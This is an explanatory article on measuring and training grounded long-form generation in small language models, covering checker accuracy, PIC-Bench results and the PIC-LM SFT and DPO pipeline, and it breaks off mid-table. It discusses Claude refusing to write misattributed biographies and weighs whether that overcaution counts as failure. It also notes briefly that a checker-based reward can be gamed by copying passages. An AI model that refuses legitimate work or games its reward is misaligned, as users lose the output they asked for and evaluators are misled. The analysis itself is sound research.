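# Grounding and faithfulness of small fine-tuned language models in long-form generation

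## What grounding means and how it is scored

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and much of what that text contained is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many practical uses need little of this stored knowledge. For example, a doctor may want a summary of one patient's file, or a company may want its help desk to answer from this year's manual. Such work usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages relevant to a question and the model answers with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) combined two kinds of memory in this way, the model's own parameters and an external store of text.

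Both memories contribute to the answer, and sentences from one look just like sentences from the other. An answer is grounded, or faithful, if the supplied sources support everything it states. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to train small models to write long, grounded answers. "Small" here means roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, few enough for one graphics card or a laptop.

### Faithful and true

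If a source says only that Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, an answer that adds her second Nobel Prize, for chemistry in 1911, is correct but contains an unsupported claim, because the addition can't be inferred from the source. If the source misprinted the year of the physics prize as 1904, an answer that repeated 1904 would be false but still faithful, because it matches the source.

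Strict scoring counts a sentence as an error if the source documents don't support it, even if the sentence is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that true additions could improve a summary. But readers can't verify them from the documents, and a model that adds true details from memory adds false ones in the same way. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported distortions or additions in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The 90% figure is a poor guide to current systems, because the pretrained models in that study already had the highest share of true additions. A stronger reason for strict scoring today is that sources are often newer or more specific than anything in the model's memory. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen et al.,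 2025) gives the example of medical guidance based on one patient's list of approved treatments, where the list has to override whatever the model learned in training.

Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. In the 2020 paper, an intrinsic hallucination distorts something in the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that a reader could not infer from it. He and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any departure from the supplied text and "extrinsic" only for conflict with the real world. The term "unsupported claim" avoids this confusion because it covers both distortions and additions, even when the additions are true.

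A document can support a claim without using the same words. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) adopts a test from earlier work, in which a document grounds a claim if an ordinary reader would generally agree that the claim is true according to the document. In the paper's example, the document states that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is that vapour can change into ice. The document doesn't state this directly, but a reader who combines the two reversed steps will agree with the claim. The definition doesn't specify how many steps the reader may combine or how much common knowledge they may use, and many disagreements between checkers and people arise from this.

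### From an answer to a score

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so evaluators score it in parts. One language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, and a second model, the checker, compares each statement with the sources. The score is the share of statements that the checker judges to be supported. Some researchers skip the rewriting and check each sentence of the answer instead. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's sentences to which the checker assigns a probability of support at or above a set threshold.

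A summary's score depends on whether it is checked by sentence or by fact. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) discusses a broadcast interview about airline delays. One speaker says airlines will blame weather and labour problems as things they cannot control. Another replies that he understands about the weather, but that labour is within their control. A model summarised this in one sentence, saying that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control and that experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts: the airlines' position on weather, their position on labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. The interview supports all of them except the experts' disagreement about the weather. The summary therefore fails if it is scored as one sentence, but gets 75% if it is scored as four facts.

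He and colleagues use the verifiable claim as their unit, which is a short statement of one event or state that makes sense on its own. It falls between a sentence and the smallest possible fact. Whole sentences can mix supported and unsupported content, as the airline summary does, and the smallest fragments tend to lose the context needed to check them. For example, "he moved there" can't be checked without a name and a place. Some sentences, such as metaphors, contain no checkable claim.

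Studies disagree on whether splitting also makes the checker more accurate. Tang and colleagues found that it raised the score of the large model GPT-4 by only 0.3 points and lowered that of their own best checker by 1.4, while requiring two to four times as many checks. But Ye and colleagues found that removing the splitting step lowered their prompted models' scores by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The better argument for splitting is probably that, without it, a long sentence with one unsupported detail counts the same as a sentence the model made up entirely.

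Precision is the share of the output's claims that the sources support. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the supplied claims that the output expresses. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be.

Suppose a task supplies 25 claims and the model writes 20. The sources support 18 of the 20 written claims, so precision is 18/20 = 0.90. The answer expresses 18 of the 25 supplied claims, so recall is 18/25 = 0.72. F1 is then 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / 1.62 = 0.80. The two counts of 18 happen to match here but can differ, because one written claim may combine two supplied ones.

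Precision alone is easy to satisfy because an output with a single supported sentence scores 1.0. He and colleagues therefore report F1 when a task requires every supplied claim (the full setting), and precision alone when the model may select among the claims (the partial setting). They also report the perfect rate, the share of outputs that score 100% on the applicable measure. The answer in the example would fail in either setting because of its two additions.

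### Why long answers are seldom clean

The perfect rate, which is the share of answers with no unsupported claims, can be low even when the average share of supported claims is high. If the sources support each claim with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *n* claims has no unsupported ones with probability *p* to the power *n*. For an answer of 50 claims, that is about 60% at *p* = 0.99 and 8% at *p* = 0.95. For nine in ten answers of this length to have no unsupported claims, only about one claim in 475 could be unsupported.

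This calculation treats claims as independent and equally risky, which is a simplification. In human labels on a set of RAG answers, Pham and colleagues found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, against 1.9% of those copied from the passages. Variation in risk between answers affects the result far more than variation within an answer, which hardly changes it. If the per-claim support rate is 0.99 in half of a model's answers and 0.91 in the other half, the average is still 0.95, but about 31% of 50-claim answers have no unsupported claims, instead of 8%.

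Published results suggest that errors bunch somewhat in this way. On a biography task with an average of 50.5 supplied claims, He et al. measured a mean F1 of 91.9% for GPT-4o, but only 7.7% of its outputs scored perfectly. If each claim independently had a 0.919 chance of being correct, between 1% and 2% of outputs would be perfect. The comparison is crude, because F1 also counts omissions and the biographies differ in length, but the predicted and measured rates are within an order of magnitude of each other.

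### Checkers and their mistakes

All of these scores depend on the checker. Human judges are the reference, but they are slow, and even a short text can require many judgments. Tang and colleagues cite a collection of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. Using a large model for each one is expensive, so Tang and colleagues trained small models to do it.

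The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. One method for making the synthetic examples starts with a claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support it only in combination, and then writes a document that includes all the pairs. This document supports the claim. Other documents each leave out one sentence from one pair. Most of these don't support the claim, and GPT-4 filters out those that still do. The training set therefore includes the same claim with nearly identical documents and opposite labels, so a model that fails to check one of the facts will label some examples incorrectly.

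Tang and colleagues also assembled a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, from collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would mislead because the sources support 15,102 of the 16,371 claims in the largest collection, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right 92% of the time there. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. Running the benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

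Scores have since risen steadily but modestly. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.1% for a 4-billion-parameter checker, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o. By mid-November 2026, the best scores were about 79.5%, achieved by nimble-v4-max, a single 27-billion-parameter model, and by a commercial product that combines the verdicts of three models, which its makers describe in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). That paper's own margin of error is about two points wide, so a one-point difference between two checkers means little.

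An average near 80% still allows many errors. One of the three models behind GauntletScore, working alone, accepted 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones. If the sources support 90 of 100 claims, a checker with those rates accepts about 80 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, so the measured precision is about 0.84 when the true figure is 0.90. Of the roughly 16 claims it rejects, about 10 are actually supported.

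*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-examined five checkers and found that their mistakes follow patterns, with the checkers relying heavily on word overlap. In summaries and long answers to questions, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording closely matched the source, a group that would include claims with a swapped name or date. They also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. Checkers that read a document in short pieces had additional trouble with claims that combine distant parts of it. GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had nearly equal scores but often flagged different claims. On five of fourteen datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged were flagged by both.

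Such errors compound when whole answers are scored. In one dialogue-summarization set, GPT-4-turbo underestimated a system's error rate by up to 12.9 points on single claims and by up to 29.8 points on whole summaries. A perfect rate is therefore less reliable than a precision. Godbole and Jia also report that, on one set of news summaries, the same checker overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for systems of about 7 billion parameters and by 0.8 for larger ones, which bears directly on comparisons between small and large models. However, they found that no checker reversed the order of two systems that human labels clearly separated, though the checkers often reported a difference where there was none or missed a real one.

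Small checkers also do poorly on claims that take several steps of reasoning to verify. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on CoverBench, a collection that includes financial tables and structured data. MiniCheck's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 59.3, against 75.1 for OpenAI's o1 with a few worked examples in the prompt. The training data was part of the problem, since adding 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples raised the CoverBench score of their own 8-billion-parameter checker from 58.5 to 66.0.

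The human labels can also be unreliable. In a filtered sample of 1,749 benchmark items, Seo and colleagues judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous items depended on outside knowledge, such as whether a nickname refers to a particular football club, and some on rounding, such as whether 1000.3 in a document supports a claim of 1000. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among nine checkers.

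Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point to a different fault. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but people who give a single verdict on a whole summary often seem to judge it by their general impression. In one benchmark, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five model judges rejected. An annotator checked a sample of 28 of those sentences against the source and found 22 unfaithful. A checker can therefore score lower because it is stricter than the people who labelled the summaries.

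### How the models are trained

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. For grounding, each input is an instruction with its sources, and each output is an answer that keeps to those sources. Training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce that answer, word by word.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the memory needed for such training. It freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The product of each pair is added to its weight matrix as a correction. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

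Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). When DPO is used to teach grounding, the preferred answer is the one with fewer unsupported claims.

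Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid the need for the separate "critic" model that older methods use to estimate the expected reward. The reward can be the share of sentences that a checker accepts, but a model can also raise this share by copying the passages it was given.

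SFT and DPO can be used together. Ye and colleagues started with a 0.6-billion-parameter checker that scored 56.3% on LLM-AggreFact, little better than guessing. SFT on the written reasoning of a 30-billion-parameter teacher raised the score to 71.3%. DPO on pairs of the small model's mistakes and the teacher's correct judgements then raised it to 73.6%.

### Why use a small model

Cost is the most obvious reason, as the $0.24 and the $107 suggest, and it matters most when a system makes millions of calls. Training with a checker in the loop is one such case, and Seo and colleagues call it impractical to compute rewards with large models over so many instances. Another reason is privacy, since a hospital or law firm that may not send its files to an outside company can still run a model on its own machine. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes,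 or about 4 when compressed. Local models also remain available and unchanged. Hobbs and Hinson note that providers can change or withdraw the hosted models in their product, which may make an exact rerun impossible, and they plan to replace these with models that they train and host themselves.

Large models still add information that is not in their sources. Hobbs and Hinson, who have a commercial interest as sellers of a checking product, cite a public leaderboard for summaries of supplied documents. In October 2026 it showed hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all worse than the 5.6% of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Greater capability evidently does not ensure grounding, so a narrowly trained small model has a chance to compete, though it gives up breadth. When Ye and colleagues left out the training examples derived from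 LLM-AggreFact, their small checker's score on that benchmark after SFT fell from 71.3% to 62.1%.

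## PIC-Bench: using all of the supplied claims or only some of them

In PIC-Bench (PIC stands for "precise information control"), He and colleagues have models write from a list of short, self-contained claims instead of a document, which leaves less room for disagreement about what the source supports. In several of the tasks, the claims come from a good human answer to the same question, so at least one answer that uses them all already exists. A confusing source therefore can't explain why a model adds or drops something.

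### Full and partial

Each test item has an instruction and a set of claims, *C*. The model writes a text, and the scoring software breaks it into a second set of claims, *C'*. In the full setting, the model is prompted to use all of the claims, "no more, no fewer", so *C'* should equal *C*. In the partial setting, the prompt says the model may use whichever claims help its answer, so *C'* only has to be a subset of *C*. The partial setting therefore uses precision, which penalizes only added claims, while the full setting uses F1, which also penalizes omissions.

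One item in the full setting asks for a biography of Donald Featherstone, who designed the plastic pink flamingo. The biography must include all 38 supplied claims, one of which is that he kept 57 plastic flamingos on his back lawn. Two of the claims give the same date of death in almost the same words, so "equal" means equal in meaning, and one sentence can cover both.

In one example of the partial setting, an actor asks whether a theatre has to provide tea bags in his housing. The 35 supplied claims come from his contract and cover the mattress, colander, can opener and much else. Only one mentions tea, and a good answer needs little more than that claim.

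| Task | Setting | What the model writes | Items | Mean claims supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityBios | Full | Biography based on Wikipedia material | 183 | 50.5 |
| PopBios-P | Full | Biography of a famous person | 111 | 20.1 |
| PopBios-CF | Full | The same biography under another famous person's name | 111 | 20.1 |
| AskHistorians | Full | Answer to a history question from Reddit | 158 | 19.2 |
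| ExpertQA | Full | Answer to an expert's question | 152 | 13.5 |
| ELI5 | Full | Simple explanation for a question from Reddit | 146 | 12.5 |
| FACTS Grounding | Partial | Answer to a question about a long document | 150 | 63.5 |
| XSUM | Partial | Summary of a BBC article in 20–25 words | 200 | 30.6 |

The full setting is harder than it looks because a list of claims can omit the links between them. One AskHistorians question asks whether tigers ever lived in Japan and, if not, how a Japanese person might have encountered one before the Meiji era. One of the 33 supplied claims is that Toyotomi Hideyoshi led invasions of Korea in the late 16th century. Another is that the Mahasattva Jataka, a Buddhist narrative, enriched the tiger's presence in Japanese art. The list doesn't connect the invasions with tigers or give the narrative's plot. A good writer would want to add that Korea had tigers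 and that the prince in the story feeds himself to a tigress, but these additions would count as unsupported claims even though they are true.

A verb that links two facts can add a new claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, discuss a sentence in which Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't establish that the victory strengthened the reputation. A model that turns a list of claims into flowing prose has to write many such links.

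### Scoring an output

He and colleagues adapted their scoring method from VERISCORE. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, extracts the verifiable claims from each sentence of the output, using the neighbouring sentences as context. The software removes duplicates, and GPT-4o mini then labels each remaining claim as supported or unsupported by the supplied list. VERISCORE was designed for open questions, where nobody can list everything a complete answer should contain, so it estimates the required number of claims from the typical length of the models' answers. PIC-Bench has the complete list, so it can measure recall directly. Scoring one open model on all eight tasks costs less than $7.

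A model could get a perfect score by pasting the list into its answer. To catch this, He and colleagues used a separate judge model, Prometheus 2, to grade each output from 1 to 5 on how well it follows its instruction. Pasted lists averaged 2.01, and answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, averaged 3.75. These grades don't affect F1 or precision. In the partial setting, an answer to the actor that described only the colander and the can opener would still have 100% precision.

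The evidence that the scoring method works comes mostly from Song and colleagues. Three people compared its extracted claims with those of an earlier method, SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. For the verification step, people labelled 320 claims against web search results. Three annotators labelled 50 of these claims independently and all agreed on 82% of them, so the task is reasonably well defined. Song and colleagues also prompted four large models to label claims this way, and GPT-4o matched the human labels best.

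He and colleagues cite this work when they describe the tools as correlating well with human judgment, but they replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini, and they check claims against a supplied list instead of search results. A clean list is probably easier to check against. In the web study, 42% of claims were inconclusive, mostly because no search result covered some part of the claim. The weaker model probably makes more mistakes, and He and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may accumulate over the two steps. Their 95% confidence intervals, often 2 to 4 points wide, account for the choice of test items but not for the checker's errors. A stronger model could do the checking, as in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VERISCORE with GPT-5.

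### Results without special training

The table gives averages, in per cent, over the six full tasks and the two partial ones. All the models were instruction-tuned, but none was trained specifically for PIC-Bench.

| Model | Parameters | Full: F1 | Full: perfect rate | Partial: precision | Partial: perfect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 69.1 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
| Hermes 3 | 8B | 71.2 | 3.6 | 77.7 | 34.7 |
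| Tulu 3 | 8B | 76.9 | 4.9 | 76.1 | 34.6 |
| Ministral Instruct | 8B | 77.3 | 6.8 | 79.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 32B | 69.9 | 7.3 | 71.5 | 31.7 |
| R1-Qwen | 32B | 78.6 | 6.5 | 75.3 | 40.1 |
| QwQ | 32B | 79.8 | 4.9 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Tulu 3 | 70B | 77.6 | 13.8 | 76.7 | 37.3 |
| Hermes 3 | 70B | 78.1 | 7.2 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70B | 82.5 | 13.1 | 74.3 | 49.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 69.4 | 16.3 | 86.2 | 65.2 |
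| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 90.5 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 67.7 |

The full-setting figures for QwQ are the means of its six task scores. He et al. report an average F1 of 70.3 and a perfect rate of 7.6%, which don't match those scores. QwQ's precision on FACTS Grounding is also 70.3, so the F1 figure may have been copied from another column by mistake.

Larger models generally did better, but the gain varied a lot. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 13.4 points of F1 for Llama, 6.9 for Hermes and only 0.7 for Tulu. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu and Hermes are built on the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the small Tulu's 7.8-point lead over the small Llama comes from later training alone. That lead is far larger than Tulu's gain from the larger size, which makes it plausible that a small model could improve a great deal with the right training. He and colleagues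 used the small Llama, the weakest of the four, to train their own model, PIC-LM.

In the partial setting, the two Llama models have almost equal averages, 73.6% and 74.3%, but opposite results on the two tasks. The larger model led on FACTS Grounding by 79.4% to 70.0% and trailed on XSUM by 69.3% to 77.2%. It got 67.0% of the XSUM summaries perfectly right, so the remaining third must have had an average precision of only about 7%, which is odd because a summary with one wrong detail would usually score much higher. Many of the imperfect summaries probably failed outright, for instance by containing no supported claims, which is a different problem from adding unsupported details to an otherwise faithful summary.

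He and colleagues also tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the full setting, F1 rose with model size up to 70 billion parameters, then fell at 405 billion. In the partial setting, precision rose with every increase in size, most of all between 3 and 8 billion. The models also differed in version, since Meta released the 1B and 3B models only in version 3.2 and the 405B model only in version 3.1. If the 70B model in this comparison was Llama 3.3, as in the main results, it was newer than the 405B model, which could explain the fall in F1.

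The three 32B models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helped them considerably in the full setting. With reasoning switched off, mean F1 fell from 69.9% to 39.8% for Qwen 3, from 79.8% to 62.9% for QwQ and from 78.6% to 71.0% for R1-Qwen. He and colleagues judged that even with reasoning on, these models were comparable to 8B models that don't reason. With QwQ's average corrected, two of the three score slightly higher than the best 8B model, Ministral, but they are four times its size and also have to generate the reasoning.

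Some of the gap between the open models and GPT-4o and Claude may come from a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. He and colleagues ran all the open models with a penalty of 1.2. In vLLM, the software they used, the penalty applies to words in the prompt as well as in the answer, so it discourages a model from repeating the names and phrases in the supplied claims, which is much of what the task requires. GPT-4o and Claude ran on their makers' servers, where this setting isn't available.

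### Biographies under the wrong name

PopBios-CF is by far the hardest task. It takes the biographies from PopBios-P and attributes each one to a different famous person. One item asks for a biography of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell as the author of *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina*, and supplies claims about how these novels made him famous. The claims are otherwise the same as those for Leo Tolstoy, so the difference between a model's two scores shows how much its memory interferes.

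Llama 3.1 8B's F1 fell from 83.5% with the right names to 23.7% with the wrong ones. Larger models weren't reliably better at ignoring what they had memorized. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 fell from 93.4% to 45.5%, while Ministral 8B scored 63.5%, higher than all three 70B models. GPT-4o scored 74.6%, with a perfect rate of 0.9%.

A model that only corrected the name would lose fewer points than Llama 3.1 8B did. In the Maxwell item, four of the twelve claims refer to the supposed author, and the others describe the novels. An answer that credited Tolstoy in those four places and kept the other eight claims would score about 67%. Llama's average of 23.7% suggests that it often discarded the supplied claims, either by refusing to answer or by writing about the person described in its training data.

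Claude 3.5 scored 1.0%, because it consistently declined to write the false biographies. The paper's appendix gives a 95% interval of 5.8% to 10.0%, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are very low. A reply that only declines makes no unsupported claims about Maxwell, but it scores zero because it covers none of the supplied claims. If the reply also explains that Tolstoy wrote the novels, it adds a claim that is true but unsupported. A biography that restores Tolstoy's name without saying so would be worse than either, because the user may never notice that the model has overridden the source.

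The best argument for treating refusal as a failure is that a model often can't tell a false claim from a recent change. If a company has appointed a new chief executive since the model was trained, this year's press release will contradict what the model learned. A model that refuses to write anything that conflicts with its training is of little use for writing from recent sources. On the other hand, nothing in the prompt marks the Maxwell biography as fiction or as a test, and reluctance to present a falsehood as fact is reasonable in a model that the public uses. He et al. themselves call complete user control over the facts "an extreme stance", and they warn that a model trained to obey its sources will also reproduce harmful content from them more readily.

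It would be clearer to count refusals separately, as failures to do the task rather than failures to stay with the source. This matters for Claude's ranking, because without PopBios-CF its average F1 in the full setting would rise from 69.4% to 83.0%. When He and colleagues put two worked examples before each request, Claude's score rose to 25.4% on the false biographies, and from 63.8% to 90.2% on ExpertQA, where no names had been switched. Some of its low scores elsewhere therefore probably also came from misreading what the task required.

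### Do models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs?

According to the paper's abstract, state-of-the-art models "hallucinate against user-provided input in over 70% of generations". This figure seems to come from the full setting, where the best untrained model, GPT-4o, had a perfect rate of 27.9%, so 72.1% of its outputs had an F1 below 100%.

But F1 also falls when a model leaves something out. If a biography expresses 49 of 50 supplied claims and adds nothing, its F1 is 99% and it counts among the 72.1%, even though it contains no hallucination in either the ordinary sense or the paper's sense of unsupported information. Omissions were common. He et al. observe that the open models tended towards low recall, especially on EntityBios, the full task with the longest lists of claims. Claude's imperfect outputs include its refusals.

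The figure also depends on the tasks and prompts. PopBios-CF, where almost no output is perfect, has a weight of one sixth in the average. Without it, the share of imperfect outputs from GPT-4o would be 66.7%. With two examples in the prompt and all six tasks, the share was 69.6%. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, where the lists are shortest, it was about 53%.

Checker errors matter more for long lists. To mark a 50-claim biography as perfect, the checker has to match about 50 written claims with the list and about 50 supplied claims with the text. If it wrongly rejected 1% of these matches, independently of each other, a perfect biography would pass only about 37% of the time. The checker can also wrongly pass an output that contains an unsupported claim. Nobody has measured either error rate for GPT-4o mini on these lists, so it is unclear how much checker errors affect GPT-4o's perfect rate of 7.7%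 on EntityBios.

The partial setting gives a better estimate of how often models add unsupported claims, because it doesn't count omissions. GPT-4o had at least one unsupported claim in 48.7% of its FACTS Grounding answers and 16.0% of its XSUM summaries, an average of 32.3%. The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 63.3%. These figures don't carry over directly to the full tasks, where the model has to fit every claim into its text and has more chances to add a link or an explanation. The full results support a weaker statement than the one in the abstract, but they are still poor for a task in which the model receives everything it needs. On average, at least 72% of each untrained model's outputs omitted a supplied claim, added an unsupported one, or both, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

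### Newer models

The Llama models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the three reasoning models from early 2025. There seem to be no PIC-Bench scores for the large models of 2026, and the closest results come from tasks that differ in important ways.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of answers to questions about images, with separate scores for covering the essential facts and avoiding contradictions. GPT-5 scored 59.9% on coverage and 64.7% on avoiding contradictions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4% and 57.3%. Neither model led on both, so the tension between completeness and restraint that separates the full setting from the partial one remained in late 2025. However, these models were interpreting images, and avoiding contradictions is an easier standard than adding nothing beyond the supplied claims.

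*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested newer models on 508 questions about patients' records. "Fact precision" ranged from 0.49 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.35 to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on how the system selected parts of the record for the model. Because the scores depend on that selection, they aren't comparable to GPT-4o's 90.2% on PIC-Bench, where the model starts with a clean list of claims.

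## PIC-LM: an 8B model trained to add nothing

He et al. trained PIC-LM to test whether a small model can learn to stay within a list of claims. They fine-tuned all parameters of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first with SFT and then with DPO. The two stages together used only 4,407 examples, none of which needed to be labeled by hand for grounding.

### Turning ordinary examples into claim lists

The training examples came from existing collections. Two are general instruction sets: No Robots, with answers written by people, and FLAN, which rewrites many older language tasks as instructions. The others supplied news summaries, biographies and, from FACTS Grounding, questions about long documents. The biographies and FACTS Grounding questions don't overlap with the items in PIC-Bench, but they are the same kinds of task. Where a collection had no reference answer, GPT-4o wrote one. He et al. left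 out creative writing, mathematics and programming, along with any answer shorter than 128 characters.

Each example then needed a list of claims. For the full setting, the claims came from the answer itself. For example, the list for a No Robots question about the most common car colour in America contains the claims in the human answer (25.9% of cars are white, 22.3% are black, and so on), and the model has to reconstruct the answer from them. For the partial setting, the claims came from the source text, so the list contains more than the answer uses.

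Automatic extraction makes mistakes, especially with vague answers, so a filter scored every answer against its own list. Full examples needed an F1 of 100%, or 90% for biographies, and partial examples needed a precision of 100%. This left 2,906 full examples and 1,501 partial ones. The model therefore learned from answers that matched their lists almost exactly, even when GPT-4o had written them. This helps explain how it could later match GPT-4o.

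SFT ran for two passes over the examples in batches of 128, or about 70 updates. With more passes, the model tended to reproduce the reference answer even when some of the answer's claims were missing from the prompt. That would have spoiled the next stage, which depends on the model writing a different answer when the prompt lists fewer claims.

### Two answers, two possible pairs

DPO needs pairs of answers. A common way to get them is to sample several answers to each prompt and pay for a large model to score them. He and colleagues found a cheaper way that reuses the SFT examples. Each example has an instruction *I*, a list of claims *C* and a reference answer *y*. A program removes some claims at random, leaving a shorter list *C′*. The SFT model then writes a new answer, *y′*, from *I* and *C′*. Either answer can be the better one, depending on which list is in the prompt.

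| Claims in the prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What is wrong with the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*, the whole list | *y* | *y′* | It omits the removed claims |
| *C′*, the shorter list | *y′* | *y* | It states claims that the prompt no longer contains |

Each example contributes only one of these pairs. To choose between them, He and colleagues estimate which answer follows the instruction better. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct serves as a reference model. It receives the instruction without any claims, and the program reads off the log-probability it assigns to each answer, averaged over the last *L* tokens (the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time):

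ℓ(*y*) = (1/*L*) log *p*(last *L* tokens of *y* | *I*)

Δ = ℓ(*y*) − ℓ(*y′*)

*z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The normalized log-probability drop, *z*, lies between 0 and 1 and is high when *y′* is much less probable than *y*. If *z* is above a threshold τ, the example yields the pair with the whole list; otherwise it yields the pair with the shorter list.

The threshold is 0.5 in the full setting, so *y* wins whenever it is the more probable answer. In the partial setting the threshold is 0.3, so *y′* wins only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 2.3 times that of *y*.

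### A five-claim biography

Suppose the instruction asks for a short biography of Mary Anning, and the prompt supplies five claims: she was born in 1799, she was born in Lyme Regis, she collected fossils, she found a plesiosaur skeleton in 1823, and she died in 1847. The reference answer *y* covers all five. The program happens to remove the claims about her birthplace and the plesiosaur. From the remaining three, the SFT model writes *y′*: "Mary Anning, who was born in 1799, collected fossils. She died in 1847."

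If the average log-probability is −1.2 for *y* and −1.5 for *y′*, then Δ = 0.3 and *z* = 0.57. Because *z* is above 0.5, the prompt keeps all five claims and *y* is the preferred answer. The other answer, *y′*, has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5 against this list, for an F1 of 0.75. Training on the pair discourages omitting the two missing claims.

If the averages are swapped, Δ = −0.3 and *z* = 0.43. The prompt now contains only three claims, and *y′* is the preferred answer. The reference answer covers all three but also mentions Lyme Regis and the plesiosaur, so its precision is 3/5, its recall 3/3 and its F1 again 0.75. Both additions are true, but this prompt doesn't support them, so training makes *y* less likely.

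A pair from the training data shows how strict this can be. The question is why Diana became a princess. The rejected answer is that she married Charles, the prince of Wales. The preferred answer gives the date and place of the wedding and calls the groom only "The Prince of Wales". None of the claims in the prompt includes his first name, so "Charles" is unsupported, though almost any reader would know it.

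The method is less exact in the partial setting, where a reference answer uses only some of the claims. If the program removes only claims that *y* never used, the shorter list still fully supports *y*, so a preference for *y′* doesn't reflect better grounding. If the prompt keeps the whole list, both answers may be faithful, and the preferred one is often just fuller.

### Training on the pairs

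DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the SFT model. For an answer *y* of |*y*| tokens, let

*r*(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) log [π(*y* | *I*, *C*) / π_SFT(*y* | *I*, *C*)]

This is the amount by which training has raised the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Here *C* stands for whichever list is in the prompt. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training maximizes

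log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) and β is 5. At the start both values of *r* are zero, so the objective is log 0.5, or −0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's average by 0.1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.2, β times the bracket becomes 1, and the objective improves to −0.31.

Ordinary DPO doesn't divide by length. The division matters here because *y′* starts from fewer claims and so is usually shorter than *y*. Without it, the longer answer would contribute more to the objective because it has more tokens. He et al. made one pass through the pairs, which took only about 35 updates.

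### Scores after each stage

| Model | Full: F1 | Full: perfect rate | Partial: precision | Partial: perfect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
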